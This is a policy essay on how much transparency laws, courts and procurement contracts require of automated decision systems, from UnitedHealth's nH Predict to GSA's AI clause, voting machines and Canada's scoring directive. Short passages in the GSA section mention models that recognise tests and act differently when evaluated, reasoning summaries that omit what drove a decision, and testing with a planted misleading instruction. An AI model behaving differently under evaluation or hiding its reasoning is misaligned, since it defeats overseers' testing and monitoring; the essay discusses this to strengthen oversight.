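The case for letting deployers decide assumes that they want to catch errors. A lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict shows why some might not. The American insurer UnitedHealth offers Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide the government's health cover for older people. When members leave hospital for a nursing facility, naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth's parent group bought in 2020, reviews how long the plan should keep paying. It has used nH Predict in these reviews since July 2019. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay and what help she will need afterwards, based on similar past patients.

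Patients and their families allege that the companies let the tool's predictions replace doctors' decisions and cut off care that patients still needed. Cofone recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that managers had told clinical staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction. For a single 20-day stay, that would be less than five hours. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after naviHealth and the tool arrived. The increase doesn't prove that the tool caused the denials, because naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures.

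UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians can refuse coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. Nurses and therapists known as care coordinators can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one, and they use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. So even by the company's account, the tool can affect when a patient's coverage is reviewed, though a coordinator sets the date and a physician makes any decision to end coverage.

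The lawsuit also alleges that patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but that fewer than one in 500 appealed. If both figures are right, an insurer that refused 100,000 patients would face fewer than 200 appeals and reverse fewer than about 180 refusals, while more than 99,800 would never be reviewed. The 90 percent figure can't be applied to those unreviewed refusals, because the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases.

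These figures also suggest how little a deployer might gain from catching its own errors. Suppose that a wrongful refusal saves an insurer $10,000, and that the insurer has to pay only if the patient appeals and wins. If wrongly refused patients appeal and win at the alleged rates, the expected cost of the error is

$10,000 × 1/500 × 9/10 = $18

An insurer that cared only about money wouldn't pay $50 per case for a system that helped its staff find such errors, even though each error costs a patient $10,000. Regulators, reputation and professional ethics give insurers reasons to pay for it, and the calculation isn't evidence of UnitedHealth's motives. But a buyer that knows the cost of an error may still not pay to prevent it if somebody else bears that cost. A benefits agency under pressure to cut spending has a similar incentive.

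### What the court ordered

The patients' lawyers asked for documents about how nH Predict was built and used. UnitedHealth had already handed over more than 5,500 documents, but it resisted much of the request, including further disclosure about the tool's design, the company's internal AI Review Board and government investigations. It called the requests a "fishing expedition" that went beyond the remaining legal claims.

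The judge allowed a large part of the request in March 2026. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the companies to produce:

- documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- the names of the people who developed it
- the AI Review Board's records on the tool, and the names of the board's members
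- records of government investigations into the use of AI in these coverage decisions
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who make recommendations about this care, going back to November 2017
- projected savings from the purchase of naviHealth, as far as they concern this kind of care.

The judge refused to order disclosure of the tool's source code, data and rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. An earlier ruling had dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. A contract claim survived, based on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The judge wasn't persuaded that the code was relevant to whether the company had kept that promise.

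The patients' lawyers may therefore find out whether managers rewarded staff for following the tool, but they can't rerun the tool to see how often its predictions were wrong. The legal claim determined how much they could see. If the sentence in the plan documents had been vaguer, they might have had no claim left and seen nothing.

Cofone considers the order a good example of disclosure matched to a purpose, since it sent particular documents to particular people without publishing any code. But the order came very late. The patients sued in 2023, more than four years after naviHealth began using the tool for UnitedHealth's members. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* that the companies then got another month to produce the documents. The court granted another short extension in May, and later that month reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and arguing over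 whether the case can proceed as a class action. A patient in a nursing facility who is deciding whether to appeal needs the information within days.

Anyone entitled to ask for UnitedHealth's denial rates before and after 2019 could have spotted the increase without inspecting the model. Cofone advises asking such questions when buying a system and at every later review. In this case, the insurer's parent group owned the company that ran the tool, so there was no independent buyer to ask them.

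### What public buyers put in their contracts

Some government bodies have written standard terms for buying AI. Amsterdam's standard clauses for algorithmic systems distinguish three things a supplier may have to provide. Technical transparency lets the city or its auditors inspect how the system works, including the code and data if necessary. Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose and the choices its makers made. The third is an explanation of how the system reached a result in an individual case. A supplier can meet the first demand by giving access and the second by providing documents, but it can meet the third only if the system is designed to produce such an explanation.

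The European Commission's model contractual clauses for AI grew out of Amsterdam's. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Like Amsterdam's clauses, the full version covers explanations of individual results. Unlike the legal duties that the EU's AI Act places on deployers, the Commission's clauses are optional and public bodies can adapt the wording, so the clauses are a starting point for negotiation.

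Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in significant decisions or in dealing with the public. The duty falls on the department, which can comply while using a completely opaque model as long as it describes the model. The standard still gives officials a reason to get the information for this record from a supplier before they sign a contract.

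In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies on what to buy. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 covers AI purchases in general. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that M-26-04, issued in December 2025, followed an executive order against "ideological biases" in government AI and imposed documentation and disclosure duties on suppliers. For any language model, agencies must obtain a minimum set of documents, such as the rules on acceptable use and a model or system card describing what the model can do and where it fails. They can also request an enhanced set with more about training, testing and controls. Both sets require only disclosure, not any particular model design.

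### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the US government buy from, went further. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause that it put out for comment in March, included several terms that affect transparency:

| Term in the March draft | What the government gets | Can the parties change it in a particular order? |
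|---|---|---|
| The system summarises its intermediate steps | A design property | No |
| The contractor supplies existing documents on request, including on how the system makes decisions | Documents | No |
| The government can test the system with its own benchmarks at any time | Access | No |
| The contractor makes a reasonable effort to offer 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one | Access | Yes |
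| The contractor reports changes that make outputs more biased or less truthful within seven days of identifying them | Documents | Yes |

The terms in the first three rows would have been a fixed minimum. The draft listed the paragraphs that an agency and a contractor could agree to revise, and those on oversight and testing weren't among them.

The first row comes closest to setting a transparency level for a language model. If a system used reasoning, searched for information or acted as an agent, it had to "summarize intermediary steps from data input to data output". It also had to show which model had handled a request and why, and link to the sources it had used. A caseworker could see that the agent had consulted the housing rules and open the page to check that the rule applied, but she couldn't see anything the summary left out.

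The draft set no accuracy standard for the summaries, but the government could have used its right to test the system to check their accuracy. An agency could plant errors in a set of files, such as a misleading instruction hidden in a claimant's letter, and count how often the summaries revealed that the agent had acted on them. If the agency required a minimum score on this test, it would have an outcome rule, which a supplier couldn't satisfy just by producing a summary.

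GSA published a revised draft in June and took comments at a public session in July. According to Alston & Bird's blog, Alston Privacy, one objection was that summaries alone "may give a false sense of security" and that access to the unsummarised reasoning would be better. Another comment was that models may recognise a test and give the answers an evaluator expects, which would also weaken the government's benchmarks.

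### What suppliers refused

Suppliers objected that they couldn't promise even summaries. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most of its members don't own the language models in their products. They use or adapt a model from a company such as OpenAI, on that company's standard terms. They can't compel the company to disclose intermediate steps or to stop its staff from reviewing content. Yet the clause would override any conflicting commercial terms, so a contractor could be liable for something only the developer could provide.

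The association asked GSA to excuse contractors whenever a developer refused to change its terms or disclose proprietary information. That would have protected small firms from a duty they could not meet, but it would also have let a developer cancel the government's transparency requirements by refusing them.

The law firm Jenner, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, likewise noted that the June draft left contractors responsible for AI providers with which they might have no contract. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), larger companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, had other objections, to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI principles".

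GSA made several concessions. The June draft already stated that contractors didn't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes what changed in the final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is now capped at 25 percent of the order. Contractors pass the clause's duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This fits Nvidia's argument that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who wrote the model. But the clause may then not cover a developer whose model another company runs for the government, even though the developer decided how readable the model would be.

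GSA's final clause still lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety. The government can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The clause also still overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Wiley mentions no change to the requirement for summaries, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the requirement survived.

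This pattern is what one might expect when a very large customer buys from suppliers that guard their designs. A supplier can let the government test a finished product without revealing how it works, and it can't easily argue that a customer must keep using software the customer distrusts. It is harder for the government to get the design itself disclosed, because disclosure could help the supplier's competitors. Testing can partly make up for the missing disclosure when the system is a scoring model. It helps less when the system is an agent that behaves differently when its input looks like a test, because the agent's written reasoning may be the only sign of the difference.

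The duty to report changes also has a gap. Under the final clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. A new model can be more accurate and better behaved than the old one while writing down much less of its reasoning, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra. That wouldn't clearly count as any of these changes, so an agency could lose part of its ability to oversee an agent without getting a notice. Adding "or makes the system's reasoning harder to monitor" to the list would create little extra work for suppliers, at least where the developer already publishes such results.

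GSA's rules on foreign AI may also leave agencies with fewer systems whose reasoning they can read. The March draft banned foreign models, which would have excluded DeepSeek's R1, which showed users its whole chain of thought. The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to favour American models as far as possible. The final clause relaxes the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose makers publish the training data and code along with the weights, but not for models whose makers publish only the weights. Agencies may have good security reasons for avoiding a foreign model, but if American developers show only summaries, an agency that wants to read the original reasoning has fewer models to choose from.

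The industry warnings came from companies negotiating over the terms, so they are weak evidence of what suppliers will do when a contract is at stake. The clause has been in force for less than two months, which is too short to show who will turn down government work or charge more for it. It also isn't permanent, because GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal purchasing rules and plans a formal rulemaking. Suppliers can ask for further changes in the public comment round.

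## Where have courts and lawmakers fixed a minimum?

Suppliers could bargain with GSA over how much the government would see, but they can't bargain over a constitutional rule or a statute. In a few areas, courts and legislatures have required that people be able to check a system no matter how well it performs. The strictest of these rules concerns voting.

### Voting machines in Germany

About two million Germans voted on electronic machines in the 2005 federal election. The machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, stored the votes on memory modules and added them up at the end of the day. They kept no paper record of individual votes, so although polling staff could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, nobody could tell whether a machine had recorded each vote for the right party.

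Germany's national metrology institute had tested samples of the machines, the interior ministry had approved the design, and seals protected the software. But the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Supporters expected faster results, lower costs, fewer spoiled ballots and fewer counting errors. Towns and local authorities decided whether to buy the machines, so they, as deployers, had chosen the transparency level from what the manufacturer offered.

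After two voters challenged an election, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) that the use of voting machines had been unconstitutional. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

The court reasoned that citizens hand power to parliament through elections, so their trust in the result must rest on something they can verify, not just on the government's assurance that it followed the rules. Because elections in a republic are the shared business of all citizens, checking them can't be reserved for people who understand computers. The court was also concerned that one faulty or doctored program can affect every machine that runs it, while large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort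 and carries a high risk of discovery.

No amount of official testing, machine sealing or disclosure could make up for a design that left voters unable to check the count. Publishing the source code would not have helped much, because only specialists could assess it, and they would have done so long before anyone voted.

The court allowed exceptions only to serve other constitutional interests. Postal voting, for example, is harder for the public to observe but lets more people vote. Preventing counting errors also serves a constitutional interest, since every vote should count equally, but the court saw no need to choose between accuracy and checkability. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check and keep the paper for a recount, or a scanner could read ballots that voters had marked by hand. The court did not accept speed as a reason for an exception, because the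 constitution doesn't require a quick result and officials usually had a provisional one within hours anyway.

The minimum therefore required extra equipment and paper, but no loss of accuracy. Germany went further than the judgment demanded by returning to paper ballots and giving up the hoped-for savings. The 2005 results stood because, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009), there was no evidence of past errors. So the court ruled out the machines although no one had shown that they miscounted.

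The judges also held that Parliament must decide whether to allow voting machines and on what basic conditions, but that a ministry can settle the technical details, which change too fast for legislation. They upheld the statute on this basis but struck down the ministry's regulation because it had allowed machines that voters couldn't check.

### Software independence

The United States reached a similar result by more technical means. On February 10, 2021, the federal Election Assistance Commission adopted a new version of its voting system guidelines. The commission's *Major Updates of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0* lists "software independence" among the changes. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software can't cause an undetectable error in the result. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed the idea in 2006.

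Paper ballots make this possible. If officials draw n ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it, their chance of finding at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of votes that the machine recorded wrongly. If the software altered 2 percent of votes, a check of 150 ballots has about a 95 percent chance of exposing it. If it altered only 0.2 percent, which could still decide a close race, the same check has a 26 percent chance, and officials would need about 1,500 ballots to get back to 95. They never have to understand the software.

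The American standard is less strict than the German one about who must be able to check the count. It also accepts certain cryptographic systems, in which a voter uses a code to confirm that the count included her vote. Most voters would have to trust an expert that the code proves this, so such a system might not satisfy the German court.

The American minimum is also weaker in law. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* (2025) describes the guidelines as voluntary federal standards and shows state approval as a separate step. The guidelines were also slow to arrive, as Free Speech For People's *FSFP’s Statement on the U.S. Election Assistance Commission’s Vote* (2021) says software independence first appeared in a draft in 2008. The campaign group welcomed its adoption but complained that the commission had weakened other security provisions outside the proper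 procedure.

### Automated decisions by public bodies

In 2018, the French parliament passed a bill that let agencies leave more kinds of decisions about individuals entirely to algorithms. Opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can rewrite the rules it applies, so an agency might not know what rules it had used to make a decision, and the public couldn't know either.

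The Council upheld the provision on June 12, 2018, but only because of the conditions attached to it:

- The agency has to tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, if she asks, describe its main characteristics. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm can't decide alone.
- She can appeal within the administration, and whoever reconsiders her case can't rely on the algorithm alone. If she goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
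- The algorithm can't use sensitive data such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin.

The agency must also understand and control the algorithm, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it handled her case. The Council concluded that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

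Under the first condition, a vendor in France can keep its secrets, but its customer then can't use the product to decide cases without a human. Trade secrecy usually has the opposite effect, as in GSA's clause, which lets a contractor withhold trade secrets and still make the sale.

The ruling is less clear about neural networks that a developer trains once and then leaves unchanged. Such a network doesn't revise its own rules, but an agency may still be unable to explain its results. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was meant to stop agencies from making automated decisions with algorithms they couldn't explain, and gave deep learning as an example. The Council's wording about explaining in detail is almost the same as the amendment's, which suggests that an unchanging network could fail too. But the Council didn't say whether a post-hoc explanation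 would be enough.

An agency can also avoid the rule by having an official approve each decision, since the Council dealt only with decisions made entirely by algorithms. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day may add very little, and the claimant would understand the result no better. France gave up some automation but didn't require any agency to use a less accurate model.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a June 2022 ruling on air passenger data (C-817/19). Under an EU directive, national police units check passengers' booking records against databases of wanted people and against "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group argued that the system violated passengers' rights. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, ruling that the units may not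 use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

The court's first reason was the wording, since criteria that a system can change by itself aren't pre-determined. Its second was that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the official who has to review the match can't do so. The passenger may also lose her right to an effective remedy in court, because she can't show that the program discriminated against her.

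The judgment gives different people different levels of access, much like the role-by-role definition of transparency that Brännström and colleagues proposed for the recruitment tool:

- The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. She doesn't necessarily get to see them at this stage.
- If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them. So must she, unless this would threaten state security.
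- The officials reviewing matches need clear, objective rules for doing so and must keep records. Where their conclusion differs from the computer's, theirs takes priority.
- The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases.

The court excluded self-learning systems, so the police lost the chance to find suspicious patterns that no official had thought to describe. The court did not weigh how many more suspects these systems might have caught, but it did treat the existing system's "fairly substantial" number of false matches as a reason for careful human review.

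The exclusion may not apply widely, since it depends partly on a word in one directive. The argument about remedies could apply much more widely, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated, and models that aren't self-learning can also be opaque.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The oldest of these minimums applies mainly to private companies. Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to name the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually used. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Congress wanted to make discrimination harder to hide and to help applicants correct mistakes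 or improve their chances.

With a scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for some other group. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts either of two groups, applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Here is an invented example in which the pass mark is 180:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
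|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Debt compared with credit limits | 30 | 55 | 58 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Recent applications | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| **Total** | **108** | **180** | **172** |

She lost the most points on payment history (35) when compared with applicants who just passed, and on debt (28) when compared with all applicants. Both methods are lawful, so two lenders using the same readable scorecard could truthfully give her different main reasons. Lenders also don't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so they can simply list "length of credit history" as a reason.

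A lender with a complex model can't read each input's contribution off a scorecard, so it usually estimates the contributions, often with a method from the same family as SHAP, and translates the largest negative ones into standard phrases. The letter therefore has the same weaknesses as other post-hoc explanations. For example, if two runs of SHAP give different results, the resulting letters may give different reasons.

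The duty has influenced the design of some models. One common technique forces a model to treat each input consistently, so that an extra missed payment, for example, can never raise a score. A lender can then cite missed payments as a reason for refusal, knowing that fewer missed payments would not have lowered the applicant's score in this model. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax began selling a neural network constrained in this way so that it could produce reasons for refusals. The constraint can reduce accuracy where the real pattern is less regular. Lenders also have other reasons to use simple models, such as easier testing, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's long reliance on scorecards is due to this law.

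The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, once treated the duty as a limit on the choice of model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate them. In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said lenders couldn't tick a reason on its sample form if that reason didn't accurately describe why the model had refused someone.

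The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, in 2026 it also withdrew its advice on lending programmes for underserved communities, calling it outdated, after rolling back its fair-lending rule.

The circulars only interpreted the duty, so withdrawing them didn't repeal it. A lender that can't say why its model refused someone is still breaking the law. But there is no longer a federal document stating that complexity is no excuse, and the lender has less reason to expect the bureau to act. Cautious banks will probably keep validating their explanations, while less cautious lenders may go back to picking the closest reason on a checklist.

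Other authorities are still active. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that lenders may discriminate indirectly when they base credit decisions on applicants' rent and job records. The duty to give reasons doesn't prevent this, because "rental history" can be an accurate reason and still be a proxy for race. Someone has to compare refusals across groups to detect the discrimination.

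From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant will be able to spot a wrong rent figure, for example, but won't learn how much it affected the decision. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they can also protect people who already have a loan.

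### Where judges stopped short

American courts have been less willing to set a minimum when no statute provides one. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The tool's maker treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

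In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence even though the trial judge had seen a risk score whose weights were secret. It noted that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court ruled that judges can't use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores must also include written warnings to the judge that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised questions about whether it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

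The warnings give a judge good reasons to distrust COMPAS but no way to tell which scores are wrong, so she can only discount all of them or none. Checking the inputs helps only if the mistake is in the inputs, and Loomis's complaint was about how COMPAS turned them into a score.

It is also unclear whether secrecy improved the scores. Rudin's 2018 paper on black-box models describes a few short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS. Wisconsin may therefore have been able to require a readable tool with little or no loss of accuracy. The court didn't have to consider whether such a tool existed, because it had decided that the constitution didn't require one.

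Teachers in Houston got further in court. Their school district rated them with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but said it couldn't correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores.

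In May 2017, a federal judge let the Houston teachers' due process claim go to trial, without deciding whether they should win, and rejected their separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use. He reasoned that if secret algorithms didn't allow a fair procedure, the remedy was to overturn the dismissal policy and leave the company's trade secrets alone. The French Constitutional Council took a similar approach a year later. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over such scores while they remained unverifiable. The settlement set a minimum for Houston's teachers but bound no other district.

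In Wisconsin the score was officially one consideration among many, while in Houston it could end a career by itself. This is a reasonable ground for treating the cases differently if the other considerations actually decide the outcome. A court that accepts an official's word that they do is relying on the same kind of human involvement that can exempt a French agency from the Council's rule.

### How far these reasons extend

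The right to an effective remedy is the broadest of the reasons behind these minimums. It applies wherever a decision might violate someone's legal rights, and the information that person needs depends on what they have to prove. Someone refused a loan who suspects a data error may need a single figure, while a passenger alleging discrimination may need the program's criteria and the results for other people.

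The German argument from equal citizenship is stricter but applies to fewer systems. It gives every citizen a right to check an election, including those who lost nothing, because elections belong to all citizens. Few people would insist that every citizen be able to follow a bank's lending model. The argument would be stronger for a system that decided who could vote or set a tax for the whole population.

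American election officials can check a result without understanding the software because they can count the stored ballots. This kind of check works only if someone can find the right answer another way, as with some benefits decisions. If the law fixes a rent allowance by formula, a caseworker can recalculate a sample of files herself, and the agency can safely use software that nobody there understands. A fraud-risk score can't be checked this way, because there is no separate record of the right score. An investigation shows only whether a particular claim was sound, and the agency doesn't investigate people with low scores. Claimants therefore need reasons when an agency uses this sort of system.

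The constitutional rules bind the state and mostly don't apply to private companies, so a legislature has to extend the duty to them, as Congress did for credit. The argument for doing so is weakest for a private hospital's diagnostic model, because a patient mainly wants a correct diagnosis and nobody is refusing her anything. If an opaque model detects more tumours and doctors can confirm its findings with a biopsy, none of these precedents gives much reason to forbid it.

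Language models fit the existing rules awkwardly. Suppose a French agency lets one decide claims by itself. The model's weights don't change while it works, so in that sense it isn't self-learning. But the developer may replace the model with a new version, and an agent that keeps notes between cases may gradually change how it decides. The agency would have to control and validate both kinds of change, and explain in detail how the system handled each claim. The chain of thought is the obvious source for that explanation, but it can omit what actually influenced a decision, and many customers see only a summary of it.

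The EU court's passenger judgment would be even harder to satisfy. An official can write the criteria into the model's instructions in advance, but the weight the model gives each one isn't written down anywhere.

A lender using a language model would have the opposite problem, because the model will always produce a fluent reason for refusing someone, but Regulation B requires the real one. The lender could check by taking applications for which the model gave high debt as the reason, lowering the debt figure and running them again. If the refusals hardly ever change, debt probably wasn't the principal reason, and the refusal letters would be inaccurate however specific they sounded.

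None of these precedents sets a minimum for how well a developer can monitor its own models. They all begin with someone who can complain about a decision or an election, and when OpenAI released a less monitorable model in September 2026, there was no refused applicant or misled voter to bring a case. The nearest precedent is the German court's point that a failure in one program can affect every machine that runs it, just as a failure in one model can affect the thousands of organisations that use it. But the court concluded that ordinary citizens must be able to check for themselves, and a developer's staff and monitoring software couldn't meet that standard. A legislature that wanted a minimum for monitorability would therefore have to base it on public safety and decide which experts to trust with the checking.

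## Where does the required level vary with the use?

The rules on voting machines and credit refusals apply in full to every machine and every refusal. Most AI regulators instead ask for more transparency where a system can do more harm. The organisation that wants to use or sell a system is usually the first to judge how much harm it can do.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government uses a points system to make this judgement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that federal departments use to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules, gives June 24, 2026 as the compliance deadline for systems already in use.

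Before a department puts a system into use, it has to complete and publish a questionnaire. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Data, such as whether the system uses personal information | 55 |
| Impact on people's rights, health, finances and so on | 52 |
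| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department is doing to reduce the risk. If it earns at least 80 percent of these mitigation points, it can take 15 percent off its risk score:

score = 0.85 × risk points, if mitigation points ≥ 0.8 × 77

score = risk points, otherwise

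The score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I goes up to 25 percent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100.

Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum. This puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system moves to Level II, where software can decide by itself. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. Departments earn some of these points by consulting colleagues and keeping audit trails, which are worth doing but don't make a wrong refusal any less harmful.

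The weights also give opacity little influence. The algorithm questions are worth at most 9 percent of the total, and they cover other matters, such as whether the system learns as people use it. Harm counts for more, but not enough to decide the level by itself. A system with maximum points for impact and type of decision, and none for anything else, would have 60 points and be at Level II. A system that harmful would almost certainly score points elsewhere, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III.

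Departments answer the questions themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it means a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its system.

### What the four levels require

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision from that November, sets out the requirements for each level. These are the main ones that affect transparency and review:

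| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | Published account of how the system works in general | Also the reasons for any refusal, given to the person | As Level II | As Level II |
| **Human involvement** | Software can decide; staff can override it | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| **Expert review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
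| **Who approves it** | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The explanation of a refusal must include the main reasons for the system's output, such as the weights of certain factors, and how officers used that output. The draft doesn't specify whether these reasons must come from the model itself, so a department might try to meet the duty with a post-hoc explanation.

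Under the Canadian directive, the minimum explanation owed to a refused claimant changes only once, between Levels I and II. A person facing an irreversible Level IV decision gets no fuller explanation than someone at Level II. The higher levels add human decision-makers, reviewers and more senior approval, so the system varies in who must examine it, but less in what claimants are told than its four levels suggest.

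### A Level I system

Employment insurance, which pays Canadians who have lost their jobs, is an example of how a department can reach the lowest level. When an employer sends new information about a former worker, officers may have to recalculate her benefit. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, rising to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

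To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest on its own records. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims with no predicted change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

The assessment, on an older version of the form, gave the system 30 points and put it at Level I. The points came from:

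- data, with 18 points, including four each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other computer systems
- the effects of the decision, with seven points, one for each of seven questions on matters such as reversibility and the claimant's finances
- the rest of the form, with five points, two of them because the department couldn't otherwise deliver the service efficiently.

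The algorithm got no points. The department answered that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, although a random forest typically combines hundreds of decision trees. Later in the form, it said the system could not produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. Both answers could be true if the first was about the general method and the second about individual claims, but a claimant would care about the reasons for the decision on their own claim.

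The department reported that the model correctly identified claims with no change 90 percent of the time. The form doesn't specify what the 90 percent is a share of. If one in ten of the claims marked "no change" should have changed, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people receiving too much or too little. The department described the worst case as the model marking a claim "no change" when the claimant was owed more. It still rated the likely effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact".

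As safeguards, officers check a random sample of the claims that the model marks as unchanged and recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about. But under the rules that applied to this assessment, a Level I system didn't have to notify anyone, so an underpaid claimant might have no reason to ask. The 2024 draft would require a notice even at Level I.

For most people the stakes were probably low, and a quick decision on a neglected claim has value. But the classification depended on the department's own estimate of the harm, and it also exempted the department from outside review. At Level II, the department would have had to consult an expert, who could have asked how many of the model's mistakes left claimants underpaid.

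Public Services and Procurement Canada also applied the 15 percent mitigation deduction when it assessed another AI system. It reduced the risk score from 54 to 46, rounded to a whole number, and placed the system at Level II.

### How departments have applied the directive

Outside review starts at Level II, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets each department choose its own reviewers. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials acknowledge that assessments vary in quality and that departments don't have to work with the central team that maintains the questionnaire.

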